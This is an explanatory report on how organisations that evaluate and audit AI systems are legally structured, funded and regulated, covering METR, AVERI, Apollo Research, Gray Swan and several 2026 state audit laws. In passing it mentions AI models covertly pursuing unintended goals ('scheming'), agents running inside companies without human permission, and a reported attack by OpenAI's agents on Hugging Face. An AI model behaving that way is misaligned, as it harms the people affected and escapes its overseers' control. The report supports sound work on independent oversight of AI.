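# Legal structures for organisations that evaluate and audit AI systems

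## What AI evaluators do and what a legal form decides

AI evaluators are organisations that test AI models or systems and report what they find. AI auditors are outside organisations that check a developer's claims and practices against a stated standard, using information the developer does not publish. Readers of their reports include officials deciding how to regulate a model, businesses deciding whether to buy it, and insurers pricing its risks. Few of these readers could repeat the work, so they have to judge how far to trust the organisation that did it.

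Every organisation that evaluates AI systems needs a legal form. In the United States it may be a nonprofit corporation exempt from income tax, an ordinary business company, or a public benefit corporation (PBC), which is a for-profit company whose directors must by law balance shareholders' returns against a stated public benefit. It may also be part of a government, or combine a nonprofit with a company. The legal form determines who may take any surplus and who controls the board, and it limits where the organisation can raise money. It leaves much else undecided, including much of what people mean when they call an evaluator independent.

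### Evaluation, verification and audit

People in the field use the words "evaluation", "verification" and "assessment" loosely. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines them for work on "frontier" systems, meaning general-purpose AI no more than about a year behind the best available. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of an AI model or system, or of the organisation operating it. Running a model through a set of hacking tasks and counting its successes is an evaluation. Verification means confirming whether a particular claim or commitment is true, for example a developer's figure for the computing power it used in training. An assessment involves evaluation, verification or both.

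An audit is a more demanding kind of assessment. A qualified party systematically examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to assure others that the stated information is accurate or that the organisation meets the applicable standards. For a frontier AI audit, Brundage and colleagues add that the auditor must be a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information, which can include model internals, governance records and interviews with staff. They also want auditors to examine the company as a whole, because models it uses only internally can still cause harm. Test scores alone fall well short of this, however good the tests. Brundage and colleagues grade audits on four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest.

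METR, a research nonprofit that studies whether the developers of advanced AI agents are on track to lose control of them, tested early versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude, and some observers mistook it for an auditor. In May 2024 Beth Barnes, its head of research, clarified that METR had not intended to claim that it had audited anything or was providing meaningful oversight. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and had neither the right nor the responsibility to tell anyone outside the companies what it found. There was also no formal expectation that its results would inform a decision to release a model. Its access was too limited for meaningful oversight as well. In the GPT-4 exercise, the testers could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), and they never had the final version, which had improvements relevant to some of the abilities they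 were testing.

These shortcomings came from the terms of the engagement, which determined what the testers could see, whom they could tell, and whether anyone had to act on their findings. They had nothing to do with METR's skill or nonprofit status, and an organisation with a different charter would have produced the same informal pilot on the same terms.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) is a second body that outsiders could easily mistake for an auditor. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher and lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*, formally announced it on 15 January 2026, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Brundage's *The Launch of AVERI* describes a think tank that works to make third-party auditing effective and universal. It plans some pilot audits but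 does not aim to become an auditor itself.

### What a legal form fixes

State law creates an American nonprofit corporation, and federal tax law determines whether it pays income tax. A 501(c)(3) organisation is a nonprofit that is exempt because it serves a purpose listed in that section of the tax code, such as charity, education or science. The "Inc." in an organisation's name does not show whether it is a nonprofit. METR's *Privacy Notice* gives its full name as Model Evaluation and Threat Research, Inc., a 501(c)(3) nonprofit incorporated in Delaware. The contracting party in Gray Swan's *Terms of Service* is Gray Swan Security Inc., a for-profit AI security company.

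The forms differ most in how they treat profit. An ordinary company or a PBC may pay dividends, and its shareholders may also gain by selling their shares. *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise* (Hwang and Lund, 2025) explains that a nonprofit may earn more than it spends but may not distribute the surplus to the people who control it, whether members, officers, directors or trustees. This rule, called the non-distribution constraint, permits salaries, benefits and limited kinds of performance pay. It also means that a nonprofit has no shares to sell, so it must raise money through gifts, grants, loans and fees.

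Legal form also affects who controls the board. Shareholders elect a company's directors and can vote them out, and venture investors often negotiate a board seat as a condition of investing. A nonprofit has no shareholders. Some nonprofits give members a vote, but in many the sitting directors choose their successors. This prevents investors from electing a board that would change the mission, but it also means that nobody outside can vote out a board that has lost interest in it.

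Directors of an ordinary company owe their duties to the corporation and its shareholders, while directors of a PBC must weigh the shareholders' interests against the stated benefit. A nonprofit's directors owe their duties to the organisation and its purposes. These duties have little effect unless someone is able and willing to enforce them. Shareholders can sue directors on the company's behalf, and they have their own money at stake. Few people have a comparable incentive to hold a nonprofit's directors to their duties. State attorneys general officially oversee nonprofits, but Hwang and Lund note that these offices generally lack the resources and motivation to monitor them closely, and that donors may not pay enough attention to catch managers who serve themselves. In a Delaware PBC, shareholders hold the power to enforce the balancing duty, so the public that the company is meant to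 benefit must rely on investors to enforce it.

None of these legal forms gives the people who rely on an evaluator's reports a vote on the board or a right to sue the directors for neglecting the mission. Those people have power over the organisation only if a contract, charter or statute gives it to them.

Finally, the legal form decides what happens to an organisation's assets when it closes. A company pays its creditors and divides the remainder among its shareholders, whereas a 501(c)(3) organisation must leave the remainder to another exempt purpose or to a government. This restriction also applies when charitable work moves into a company. Apollo Research, which tests models for "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals their developers did not intend), left its charitable host in January 2026 to become a PBC. According to Apollo Research (2026), the new company bought the intellectual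 property it wanted from the nonprofit at a price set by an outside valuer, and the nonprofit's remaining funds are to go towards the old mission.

Legal forms vary widely among organisations doing related work. Transluce, which builds tools for inspecting AI models, describes itself as a non-profit research lab. FAR.AI, another research group, incorporated in 2022 as a 501(c)(3), according to its disclosure page, *We are committed to transparency*. Government testers, by contrast, have no shareholders or self-perpetuating board and answer to the officials who set their budgets and priorities.

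| Organisation | Main work in this field | Legal form |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Tests of AI agents, risk assessments, incident investigations | 501(c)(3) nonprofit, incorporated in Delaware |
| AVERI | Research and advocacy on auditing, with some pilot audits planned | 501(c)(3) nonprofit |
| Transluce | Tools for testing and inspecting models | Nonprofit |
| FAR.AI | Research, and paid services for organisations building frontier models | 501(c)(3) nonprofit |
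| Apollo Research | Evaluations for scheming, and a product that monitors AI agents | Public benefit corporation |
| Gray Swan | Security testing and AI security products | For-profit company |
| UK AI Security Institute; US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Testing of models before release | Government bodies |

### The non-distribution constraint as a reason for trust

The leading economic explanation for why customers might prefer an organisation with no owners comes from the legal scholar Henry Hansmann, who called it contract failure in 1980. In some trades the customer cannot easily judge the service or bargain over it. A patient who arrives at a hospital in an emergency cannot shop around, and parents may struggle to tell whether a college teaches well. A seller in such a trade could cut quality, charge the same price and pass the savings to its owners. The non-distribution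 constraint weakens that temptation because nobody in control of a nonprofit may take the savings as profit. On Hansmann's account, customers therefore have a reason to choose the nonprofit even though they still cannot check its work, and nonprofits survive in such trades.

Auditing seems to fit well at first. A careless report can look much like a careful one, especially when the underlying evidence is confidential, and errors may go unnoticed for years.

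The theory is hard to apply to auditing because it concerns a buyer who wants quality but cannot see it. In the auditee-pays model, where the assessed company chooses and pays its auditor, the buyer is the developer, which knows its own systems better than the auditor does and may be content with a lenient report. The people who cannot judge the work are the users, insurers and officials who read the report, and they are not the buyers. The non-distribution constraint removes the owners' reward for giving customers less than they paid for, but the greater danger in auditing is that the auditor will favour its customer over the report's readers. A nonprofit that lives on fees faces this pressure too, because it needs the next contract to pay its staff just as a company does.

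Hansmann's theory also covers donations, which are closer to audits because the payer and the beneficiary are different people. Someone who gives money for famine relief is paying for a service to strangers and cannot easily confirm that it arrived. But the donor wants the food delivered, while a developer has no similar wish to see an adverse finding reach the public. Ira Mark Ellman's *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982) treats this distinction between donors and customers as critical. It argues that contract failure helps to explain nonprofits built to satisfy donors, but only confuses the analysis of those built to satisfy customers. If Ellman is right, an evaluator funded by donations has a sound reason to be a nonprofit, because the form reassures donors that no owner will take their money. The theory gives much less reason for an evaluator to be a nonprofit if it charges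 the companies it assesses.

Later scholars have also questioned whether the theory explains nonprofits in general. Hwang and Lund point out that nonprofits, or companies that nonprofits control, brew beer and make chocolate and furniture, which customers can judge well for themselves. College rankings have given parents some of the information that Hansmann thought they lacked. Hwang and Lund argue instead that a sincere purpose can serve some of the functions that shareholders serve in other companies. It gives managers a direction, motivates staff who care about the cause, and gives outsiders a standard to hold the organisation to. Forgoing profit makes the purpose more believable. This seems plausible for a small research group whose staff joined because of the mission. But their theory is about why such enterprises last, and they say the evidence that these enterprises do better on measures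 such as product quality is anecdotal.

*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (*American Business Law Journal*, 2026) goes further and finds that nonprofits are not generally more trustworthy. It objects to comparing a nonprofit manager's personal gain from cheating with a for-profit manager's. Hwang and Lund also cite an older empirical study by Anup Malani and Guy David (2008), which looked at whether nonprofits mention their status in their advertising and argued against the idea that the status signals quality. The manager of a nonprofit evaluator can never receive a dividend but may still want a bigger budget, a better-known institute or continued access to unreleased models, and a developer can help with all of those. Nonprofit status is therefore weak evidence that nobody has a reason to soften a report, though it is good evidence that no owner profits from a softened one.

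### Legal form, source of payment and independence in practice

Whether an organisation is a nonprofit, whether it is independent and whether the industry pays it are three separate questions, though people often use "nonprofit" to mean "independent" and "independent" to mean "not paid by the industry". FAR.AI, a 501(c)(3), discloses in *We are committed to transparency* that it works with organisations building or shaping frontier models and charges for its services so as not to subsidise private actors. The non-distribution constraint does not prevent this. A for-profit company could in principle take all its fees from insurers or governments and none from the developers it assesses.

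METR shows that an evaluator's independence can be incomplete even when its legal form and funding look favourable. It is a nonprofit funded mainly by donations, and it has not accepted funding from AI companies, though it uses model access that they provide free. In February and March 2026 it ran a pilot assessment with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI of whether AI agents inside those companies could start running without human knowledge or permission. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and non-public information about how it used and monitored them. The companies had no right to approve the final publication, which was a clear improvement on earlier arrangements that required METR to submit certain reports for approval.

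METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says the pilot was "not designed to provide robust accountability". Any company could withdraw silently before approving the use of its non-public information. Companies could also redact such information, and METR flagged a redaction only when it judged the missing material highly relevant to its conclusions. METR's work depends on good relations with developers, so it set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its core assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies. METR still stands by its conclusions.

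METR was a nonprofit both in this work and in the work that Barnes described in 2024. Its freedom to publish grew because the agreements changed, and the agreements also set the remaining limits. A developer that takes part voluntarily can decline next time, which puts pressure on an evaluator even if it has no owners.

Personal ties are even harder to infer from an organisation's legal form. Gray Swan is a venture-backed company that raised $40 million in an investment round, and RegTech Analyst's *Gray Swan raises $40m to make AI deployment secure* counts 11 recent system cards (the documents in which developers describe a model's behaviour and risks) that name it as a security evaluator. In *Fireside Chat with Zico Kolter*, the host introduced Kolter as both a founder of Gray Swan and a member of OpenAI's board. A reader of those tests would want to know about that overlap, although it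 does not prove that any test was lenient. It would matter just as much if Gray Swan were a charity.

An evaluator can have ties to regulation as well as to developers. In July 2024 Gray Swan (2024) published a statement because one of its advisers, Dan Hendrycks, was associated with SB 1047, a California AI safety bill with auditing requirements. The company took no position on the bill and promised not to design its products to satisfy those requirements. An outsider checking an evaluator would need its list of directors and advisers, its conflict-of-interest policy and the terms of its agreement with the developer. Whether the evaluator is a nonprofit or a company does not determine any of these.

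## What laws and standards require of an AI auditor

In 2026 California, Illinois and Connecticut enacted laws on who may audit or verify AI systems and on what terms. These laws cover matters that an auditor's legal form does not settle, such as how the assessed company may pay the auditor, what other ties the two may have, and what the auditor must disclose about itself. None of the laws limits the work to nonprofits or to companies, but some of their rules are easier to satisfy in one legal form than in another.

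Only the Illinois law requires a developer to hire an auditor. California and New York already had laws on frontier developers, but they only require a developer to describe how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, as the law firm Latham & Watkins explains in *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. California legislators had tried to go further. In its bill analysis *SB 813* (2026), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists several bills whose audit requirements were removed or failed, and concludes that the main obstacle was the lack of a framework for deciding who may audit and by what standards. The committee drew this conclusion from a letter by the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups, who argued that auditors should be certified professionals bound by standards and called the existing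 AI auditing field "virtually non-existent". California's two new laws supply part of the missing framework.

### California: designation and registration

California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. Under the act, the state's Government Operations Agency designates AI auditors with demonstrated expertise in assessing AI risks as independent verification organisations (IVOs). Sen. Jerry McNerney's office describes the framework as voluntary in *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, and the act does not oblige any developer to use an IVO.

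Under the act, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), an AI auditor may be an individual, a partnership, a university or similar institution, a nonprofit or a corporation, as long as it performs covered audits for someone else. The list includes all the private forms that evaluators commonly use, since ordinary companies and PBCs are both corporations. It does not mention government testers.

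Most of the detailed rules do not exist yet. By 1 January 2028 the agency must develop application requirements, criteria for designation, and procedures for suspending or ending a designation. The act sets no deadline for designating auditors, although some summaries say the state must do so by that date. The final law also does not create a state commission on AI safety standards, which was in an earlier draft and which other summaries still describe.

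Two of the criteria that the agency must consider concern independence. Under the first, an IVO may accept payment from the party it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but not on terms that make the payment, or its amount, depend on the results. Under the second, an IVO should not depend on the assessed party or its affiliates for its operations or management, and should reach its conclusions free of that party's control.

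The market-rate condition guards against a disguised subsidy. A developer that paid three times the usual price would give its auditor a strong reason to keep the client happy, even if the contract promised the same fee for an adverse report. The condition will be hard to apply until more such audits have been sold. It also leaves open whether a nonprofit may charge a token fee, and whether free use of a developer's models, which METR accepts, counts as payment.

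"Operational dependence" needs a definition too. Every outside tester depends on the developer for access to unreleased models, so a broad definition would disqualify them all. The agency will presumably adopt a narrower one, such as a developer supplying the auditor's staff or running the auditor's computer systems.

An IVO must report every year to the agency and the Legislature, starting no sooner than 12 months after its designation. The report must summarise the IVO's standards and methods and describe any changes to its governance policies or funding sources that bear on its independence. The IVO may redact trade secrets and security-sensitive material if it explains the redaction. A change of major investor or donor could therefore go unreported for most of a year.

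AB 1405, which became law on the same day, is compulsory for auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a covered AI audit in California without joining a public registry. Under the chaptered text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), an audit is covered if it assesses the internal controls, processes or systems that an AI system or model needs in order to comply with state law. A check on whether a developer follows the safety framework that California requires it to publish seems to qualify. A test of how well a model writes malicious code probably would not, unless it was part of such a check.

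The ban also covers conducting an audit, so even a nonprofit that works free of charge must register. It is less clear whether an evaluator that investigates a company on its own initiative must do so, because the act defines an AI auditor as someone who assesses a system on behalf of a third party.

AB 1405 contains more finished independence rules than SB 813:

- An auditor may not audit a company if it has a financial, business, employment or other relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair its independence. Reasonable pay for the audit does not count as such a relationship by itself.
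- It may not audit its own work, including any system or control that it materially designed, developed, implemented or operated for the client.
- Individual auditors may not seek or accept a job with the client while they are taking part in the audit.
- The auditor may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, worked for the client with material responsibility for the subject of the audit.

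The agency may add professional standards. It may also remove an auditor from the registry for breaking the rules, after giving notice and a chance to correct or contest the problem.

Licensed accountants must register, but they count as meeting the act's rules on independence and report contents if they comply with their own profession's standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing has violated the act, it refers the matter to the California Board of Accountancy. An accountancy firm can therefore keep using its existing procedures, while a specialist AI evaluator must build a compliance system around the new act. This advantage requires a professional licence, and neither nonprofit status nor a PBC charter would provide it.

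The public will learn little from the registry about who controls or funds an auditor. Registrants must supply a business name, contact details, certifications, a description of their services and their operating procedure. The list does not include owners, directors or donors.

### Illinois: a required annual audit

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, or SB 315, on 6 July 2026, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The act applies to "large frontier developers", which train models using more than a set amount of computing power and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. Each developer must hire a third party every year to audit its compliance with the act's main safety and disclosure duties, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first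 qualifies, whichever is later.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* refers only to a "third party" and does not list eligible legal forms. It forbids a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay for the audit, but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result.

The ban on financial interests names only the developer and the auditor. The act defines "affiliate" and uses the term in its revenue test, but not in the audit rule. If a developer's sister company owned a fifth of an evaluator and the developer itself held no shares, a court or regulator would have to decide whether the developer still had a financial interest. The same question would arise if one venture fund owned parts of both the developer and the evaluator. SB 813, by contrast, mentions affiliates in its rule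 on operational and management dependence.

The auditor's signed report must list the people who worked on the audit, any conflicts of interest they have, and the auditor's procedures for managing conflicts. If the auditor's founder worked on the audit and also sits on the developer's board, the board seat would be an obvious conflict to disclose. The same tie could prevent the audit altogether under AB 1405, which covers business relationships as well as financial ones.

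Illinois also requires the auditor to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", which accountancy firms already know well. The auditor must also have experience of employing or contracting with specialists in the safety of frontier models, which favours research groups such as METR or Apollo Research. An accountancy firm could meet this condition by contracting with outside specialists. A company newly spun out of a nonprofit might find it harder, because the act does not say whether it can rely on the nonprofit's record.

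### Connecticut: a pilot for up to five verifiers

Connecticut's governor signed HB 5222 on 2 June 2026, according to LegiScan's *CT HB05222* (2026). Most of the law concerns ordinary consumer protection, but Section 47 sets up a pilot programme, effective from 1 October 2027 until 31 March 2031. Under it, the Department of Consumer Protection may approve up to five independent verification organisations to check whether AI models meet standards for preventing personal injury, property damage, privacy breaches and other harms.

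The Connecticut General Assembly's *Public Act No. 26-100* (2026) requires an "independent third-party entity" but does not define independence. Applicants must submit their governance structure and policies for avoiding conflicts of interest, and the commissioner may revoke an organisation's approval after finding that it is not independent. The section does not expressly ban shareholdings or fees that depend on results. In principle this is more flexible than the Illinois approach, since an official can consider the whole organisation, but applicants cannot tell in advance which arrangements would disqualify them.

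For each risk it proposes to cover, an applicant must also define an acceptable level, choose measurable indicators, set target levels for them, and explain how it will keep checking models after verifying them. The commissioner may revoke an organisation's approval if a model it verified causes the kind of harm that the programme was supposed to prevent and the harm reflects a material deficiency in the organisation's methods. The Connecticut Office of Legislative Research's *OLR Bill Analysis sHB 5222* (2026) notes that the department must evaluate the pilot by the end of 2028, which leaves only 15 months of operation to judge.

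### Pending federal bills

A federal licence for AI auditors has been proposed but does not exist. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act in June 2026. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the draft would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license IVOs and write rules on their qualifications and conflicts of interest. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also override state laws for three years.

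On 23 July Obernolte introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) traces it to the June draft. The bill's requirements would vary with the size of the developer and include independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). OpenAI has endorsed the bill, CBS News reported in *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

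The FRONTIER Act was still a proposal in September 2026. Bullis (2026) reported in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* that members of both chambers had by then introduced dozens of AI bills. The sponsors' summary presents the act's national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulations, so the act could displace some state requirements if it passes. Until it does, an auditor planning for 2028 has to work from the state rules. Illinois lets a developer comply through a federal law, regulation or guidance document that the state has designated as equivalent, provided that it requires independent audits at least as demanding as the state's own.

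The California committee quotes a policy framework from Anthropic, itself a developer, under which an evaluator would have no financial interest in the developer and individual reviewers would have no major conflicts of interest. The framework is close to the Illinois rule but sets a stronger condition on staff. It also suggests government or pooled funding so that evaluators need not depend on any one developer.

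### European law and international standards

The European Union's AI Act assigns some checks on high-risk AI systems to notified bodies, which are organisations that a member state has authorised to assess products against EU law. Article 31 requires a notified body to have legal personality under the law of a member state. An American nonprofit or company would usually need a European entity to do this work, unless an agreement between the EU and the United States covered it. The article sets no rule on whether the body may distribute profits.

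The EU AI Act's independence rules are broader than those of the American states. A notified body must be independent of the company whose system it assesses, of any other operator with an economic interest in that system, and of the company's competitors, who could gain from a harsh report. The body, its top managers and its assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and they may not offer consultancy that would compromise their judgement. These rules apply to assessments of high-risk systems, not to ordinary pre-release tests of general-purpose models.

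ISO/IEC 42006 is an international standard for organisations that certify AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures a company uses to govern its AI work. It builds on ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for bodies that certify management systems. The general standard requires a certifier to be a legal entity, or a defined part of one, so that it can be held legally responsible. The certifier must examine its finances and sources of income and show that commercial or financial pressure does not compromise its impartiality. It may not provide management-system consultancy, and neither may other parts of the same legal entity or entities under its control, so a nonprofit certifier could not avoid the ban by setting up a consulting subsidiary.

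AEF-1, a standard for third-party AI evaluations, also covers independence, together with the evaluator's access and its right to publish.

### Whether any rule excludes a legal form

None of these rules excludes nonprofits, ordinary companies or PBCs because of their legal form. AB 1405 defines an AI auditor as "a person, partnership, or corporation" and doesn't mention nonprofits or academic institutions, which SB 813 names. But a nonprofit corporation is still a corporation, so the omission probably reflects drafting rather than a decision to exclude nonprofits. The rules also give a PBC no credit for its stated public benefit, so it would be in the same position as an ordinary company with the same owners, clients and contracts.

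An organisation without its own legal entity would find these requirements harder to meet. Some new projects begin under a fiscal sponsor, an existing charity that houses them and receives their donations. The sponsor would probably have to register or apply on the project's behalf, and its other donors, investments and programmes would become relevant to whether the auditor is independent. A project that expects to audit under these laws therefore has a reason to incorporate before it applies.

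The more common problem is that a particular owner, funder or line of business disqualifies an auditor from working for a particular client. For investor-owned firms, the main risk is selling shares to a frontier developer, because the firm then cannot carry out that developer's Illinois audit. A nonprofit has no shares to sell, but its endowment may include shares in developers. The Illinois rule sets no minimum, so even a small holding in a listed technology company could call the nonprofit's eligibility into question. A nonprofit can avoid this by changing its investments, whereas a company may need an investor's agreement to buy back shares.

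AB 1405's ban on auditing one's own work is likely to affect firms that sell products. If Apollo Research or Gray Swan had materially designed or operated a safeguard for a developer, the California law would bar it from auditing that safeguard. FAR.AI, a nonprofit, would face the same restriction on any system it had helped to build, because the rule applies regardless of who owns the auditor. Investors' expectations of growth may, however, make product sales more attractive.

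A nonprofit with few donors has a different weakness, because the American laws are more permissive about fees than gifts. California and Illinois expressly allow the assessed company to pay for an audit, but they do not give donations similar protection. A developer may pay an evaluator $500,000 for an audit if the fee is reasonable and does not depend on the result. A general grant of the same amount could count under AB 1405 as a financial relationship that impairs independence, and its status under the Illinois rule is uncertain. An evaluator that wants to audit a developer would therefore be safer charging it a fee than accepting its gift, even though many people would regard a charity funded by grants as more independent than an evaluator paid by the companies it audits.

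Donors with stakes in AI companies are harder to classify. One person may supply most of a nonprofit's budget and also own a large block of a developer's shares. If the nonprofit itself holds no interest in the developer, the Illinois ban would probably not apply. California's wider wording could cover the relationship, and an IVO would have to report a change in funding that affected its independence. A venture investor with shares in both an evaluator and a developer raises the same concern, so it applies to for-profit evaluators as well as nonprofits.

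The audit rules of the three states do not cap the share of income an auditor may receive from one source, so a single developer or donor could provide 90 per cent of it. Officials in California and Connecticut could still treat such reliance as a conflict of interest when they judge an application. The ISO/IEC 17021-1 duty to examine sources of income comes closest to addressing this reliance, but it leaves the certifier to show that any financial pressure is under control.

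Fixed compliance costs fall more heavily on small organisations. AB 1405 requires auditors to keep supporting records for at least 10 years and to pay an annual registration fee, which may not exceed the reasonable cost of running the scheme. Connecticut's applicants must develop their whole method before they have a verified client. A company can sell shares to fund this preparation, while a nonprofit needs a donor or lender to fund it before it earns any fees.

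The table below shows how the main rules apply to each legal form. Ordinary companies and PBCs share a column because these rules apply to both in the same way.

| Rule | Nonprofit | Ordinary company or PBC | Nonprofit paired with a company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eligible legal forms (SB 813, AB 1405) | Eligible | Eligible | The entity that performs the audit must qualify |
| No payment that depends on results (SB 813, Illinois) | Allowed to charge a fixed fee | Allowed to charge a fixed fee | Same rule for whichever entity the client pays |
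| No financial interest between auditor and developer (Illinois) | Cannot sell shares to a developer; must check its investments and any developer grants | Must check both its shareholders and its investments | Unclear whether an interest held by the sister entity counts |
| No operational or management dependence on the client or its affiliates (SB 813) | Free staff or computing from a developer may be a problem | Same, plus any management rights held by a developer that invests | Both entities' ties to the client are likely to matter |
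| No audit of one's own work (AB 1405) | Affects paid advice and engineering | Affects products and services sold to the client | Separation may help, but the wider conflict rule still applies |
| Annual report of relevant changes in governance policies and funding (SB 813) | A new dominant donor may need reporting | A new major investor may need reporting | Money passing between the two may need reporting |
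| Disclosure of governance structure (Connecticut) | Board and conflict policies | Board, shareholders' powers and conflict policies | Links between the two boards as well |
| Independence from the provider and its competitors (EU AI Act) | Grants from any AI company in the market need checking | Shareholdings by any AI company in the market need checking | Both kinds of tie need checking |
| No management-system consultancy (ISO/IEC 17021-1, on which 42006 builds) | Applies | Applies | Also applies to a subsidiary that the certifier controls |

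## Who pays the evaluator

An evaluator's funding sources limit its choice of legal form. An organisation that needs investors' capital has to be an ordinary company or a PBC, while one that plans to rely on donations will usually want 501(c)(3) status, because some large donors give mainly to charities. Organisations of any of these forms can take fees, government contracts and payments from an industry fund. With those sources, the legal form matters less than whether the payer can punish the evaluator for an unwelcome report.

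In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues wrote that AI assessment organisations generally relied on a mix of philanthropy and payments from frontier AI companies. They called for urgent research on alternatives to the auditee-pays model, with progress by the end of the year, but thought there was too little evidence to recommend one. The state audit laws passed since then still let the assessed company pay.

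### Philanthropy

METR's donors include foundations, individuals and the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. In August 2026 METR reported about $71 million in funding commitments over the previous six months, according to AI Engineer's *AI evaluation and safety research*.

Donations let an evaluator do research that no developer would pay for. METR's *Why donate?* lists among the organisation's work a randomised trial which found that experienced open-source programmers systematically overestimated how much AI tools helped their productivity. A company selling those tools would have had little reason to commission the trial.

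Donations also have to cover expensive staff. Barnes wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* that METR needs people who might otherwise work for frontier developers, and that fundraising limited its recruitment to some degree. Fortune reported that AVERI launched with a budget goal of $13 million for 14 staff and two years of operations, or about $464,000 per person per year including all other running costs.

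Donations are an uncertain way to meet such a budget. AVERI had raised $7.5 million when it launched, just over half its goal. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) calls philanthropic support unpredictable and too small for a field that has to grow. Donors also influence what evaluators study, even if they never ask anyone to change a result. For example, a donor worried about engineered pandemics may pay for tests of biological risk but not for tests of discrimination in hiring.

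A company or PBC can accept grants too, but it has fewer places to apply. As a reply to Barnes's post points out, some grantmakers fund only or mainly 501(c)(3) organisations.

### What METR and AVERI accept

METR and AVERI both accept free use of developers' models. They differ most on gifts from people who work at AI companies. TBPN Digest's *Miles Brundage launches AVERI, an independent AI auditing institute* (2026), a summary of an interview with Brundage, reports AVERI's rule against taking cash from companies.

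| Source | METR | AVERI |
|---|---|---|
| Cash from AI companies | Has accepted none | Reportedly accepts none from frontier developers |
| Gifts from frontier companies' staff | Refuses them | Accepts them from non-executive staff |
| Free use of models | Accepts it | Accepts it |
| Government money | A small European AI Office contract and support from the AI Security Institute | None among its named funders |

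METR's rule on donations from individual employees of AI developers used to be looser. Barnes wrote that METR was open to these donations as long as it excluded senior decision-makers and kept such gifts below half of its funding. METR now refuses any donation made "by or at the direction of" a frontier company's employee, which also covers gifts an employee routes through someone else. The rule mentions only employees, so METR would have to handle gifts from former staff and outside investors, who may own shares in a developer, under its general conflict-of-interest policy.

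AVERI's practice is close to METR's old rule. Brundage told Fortune that AVERI's donors from AI companies "would love to see more accountability". That is plausible, since people inside a company may see problems that outsiders miss. But many frontier AI experts own equity in these companies, as Brundage and colleagues acknowledge, and a damaging audit could cost such donors money. AVERI can defend the looser rule more easily than METR could, because AVERI mainly studies how auditing should work, while METR publishes findings about the companies themselves. The rule will be harder to defend if pilot audits become a larger part of AVERI's work.

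Both organisations treat free model use differently from cash, but it can be worth a lot. In July 2026 OpenAI's AI agents attacked Hugging Face, an online library of AI models. METR investigated the attack using about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI, according to *California is deciding who may verify AI*, a press report reposted by the California State Senate. METR spent the credits on a model from the same family as one involved in the attack.

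Credits cannot pay salaries, so they are a weaker incentive than cash. METR could also have afforded to buy them, since $400,000 is less than 1 per cent of the commitments it had just raised. OpenAI's control over the tool is a bigger concern, because it could withdraw the credits and, unless the agreement prevented it, see what the investigators were asking its model. A model from the same family might also share the faults under investigation and fail to detect them.

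Having several suppliers reduces the problem. Brundage lists offers of credits to AVERI from Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Thinking Machines Lab, so no single company could cut off all its computing. Making free access a duty also helps, because an evaluator has less reason to feel grateful for something the developer must offer anyway. Fortune notes that the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI expects developers of models that could pose systemic risks to give external evaluators free access for testing.

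### Fees from the companies assessed

Apollo Research takes the opposite view on fees. Its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) argues that evaluators deserve fair compensation, and Apollo generally asks the parties it works for to pay market value. It refuses work if the payment depends on the outcome. It also refuses other grants or investments from organisations that it evaluates or expects to evaluate, and it keeps staff with a financial interest in a company out of that company's evaluation. Apollo published these rules two months before it left its charitable host, so its policy of charging developers did not depend on becoming a PBC.

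Apollo's rule makes sense because a contract at a market price covers a defined piece of work, and an outsider can compare the price with what others charge. A general grant pays for no specific work, so it is harder to distinguish from a favour. California's audit laws, which protect reasonable fees but not gifts, rest on similar reasoning.

Fees can grow with demand for evaluations, and they put the cost on the company that creates the risk. They also attract large firms. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic and OpenAI committed in September 2026 to placing independent evaluators inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic then arranged for the consulting firm Accenture to build an evaluation practice. A firm that size can survive losing an evaluation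 contract much more easily than a 20-person research group can, but it may have other business with the same client to protect.

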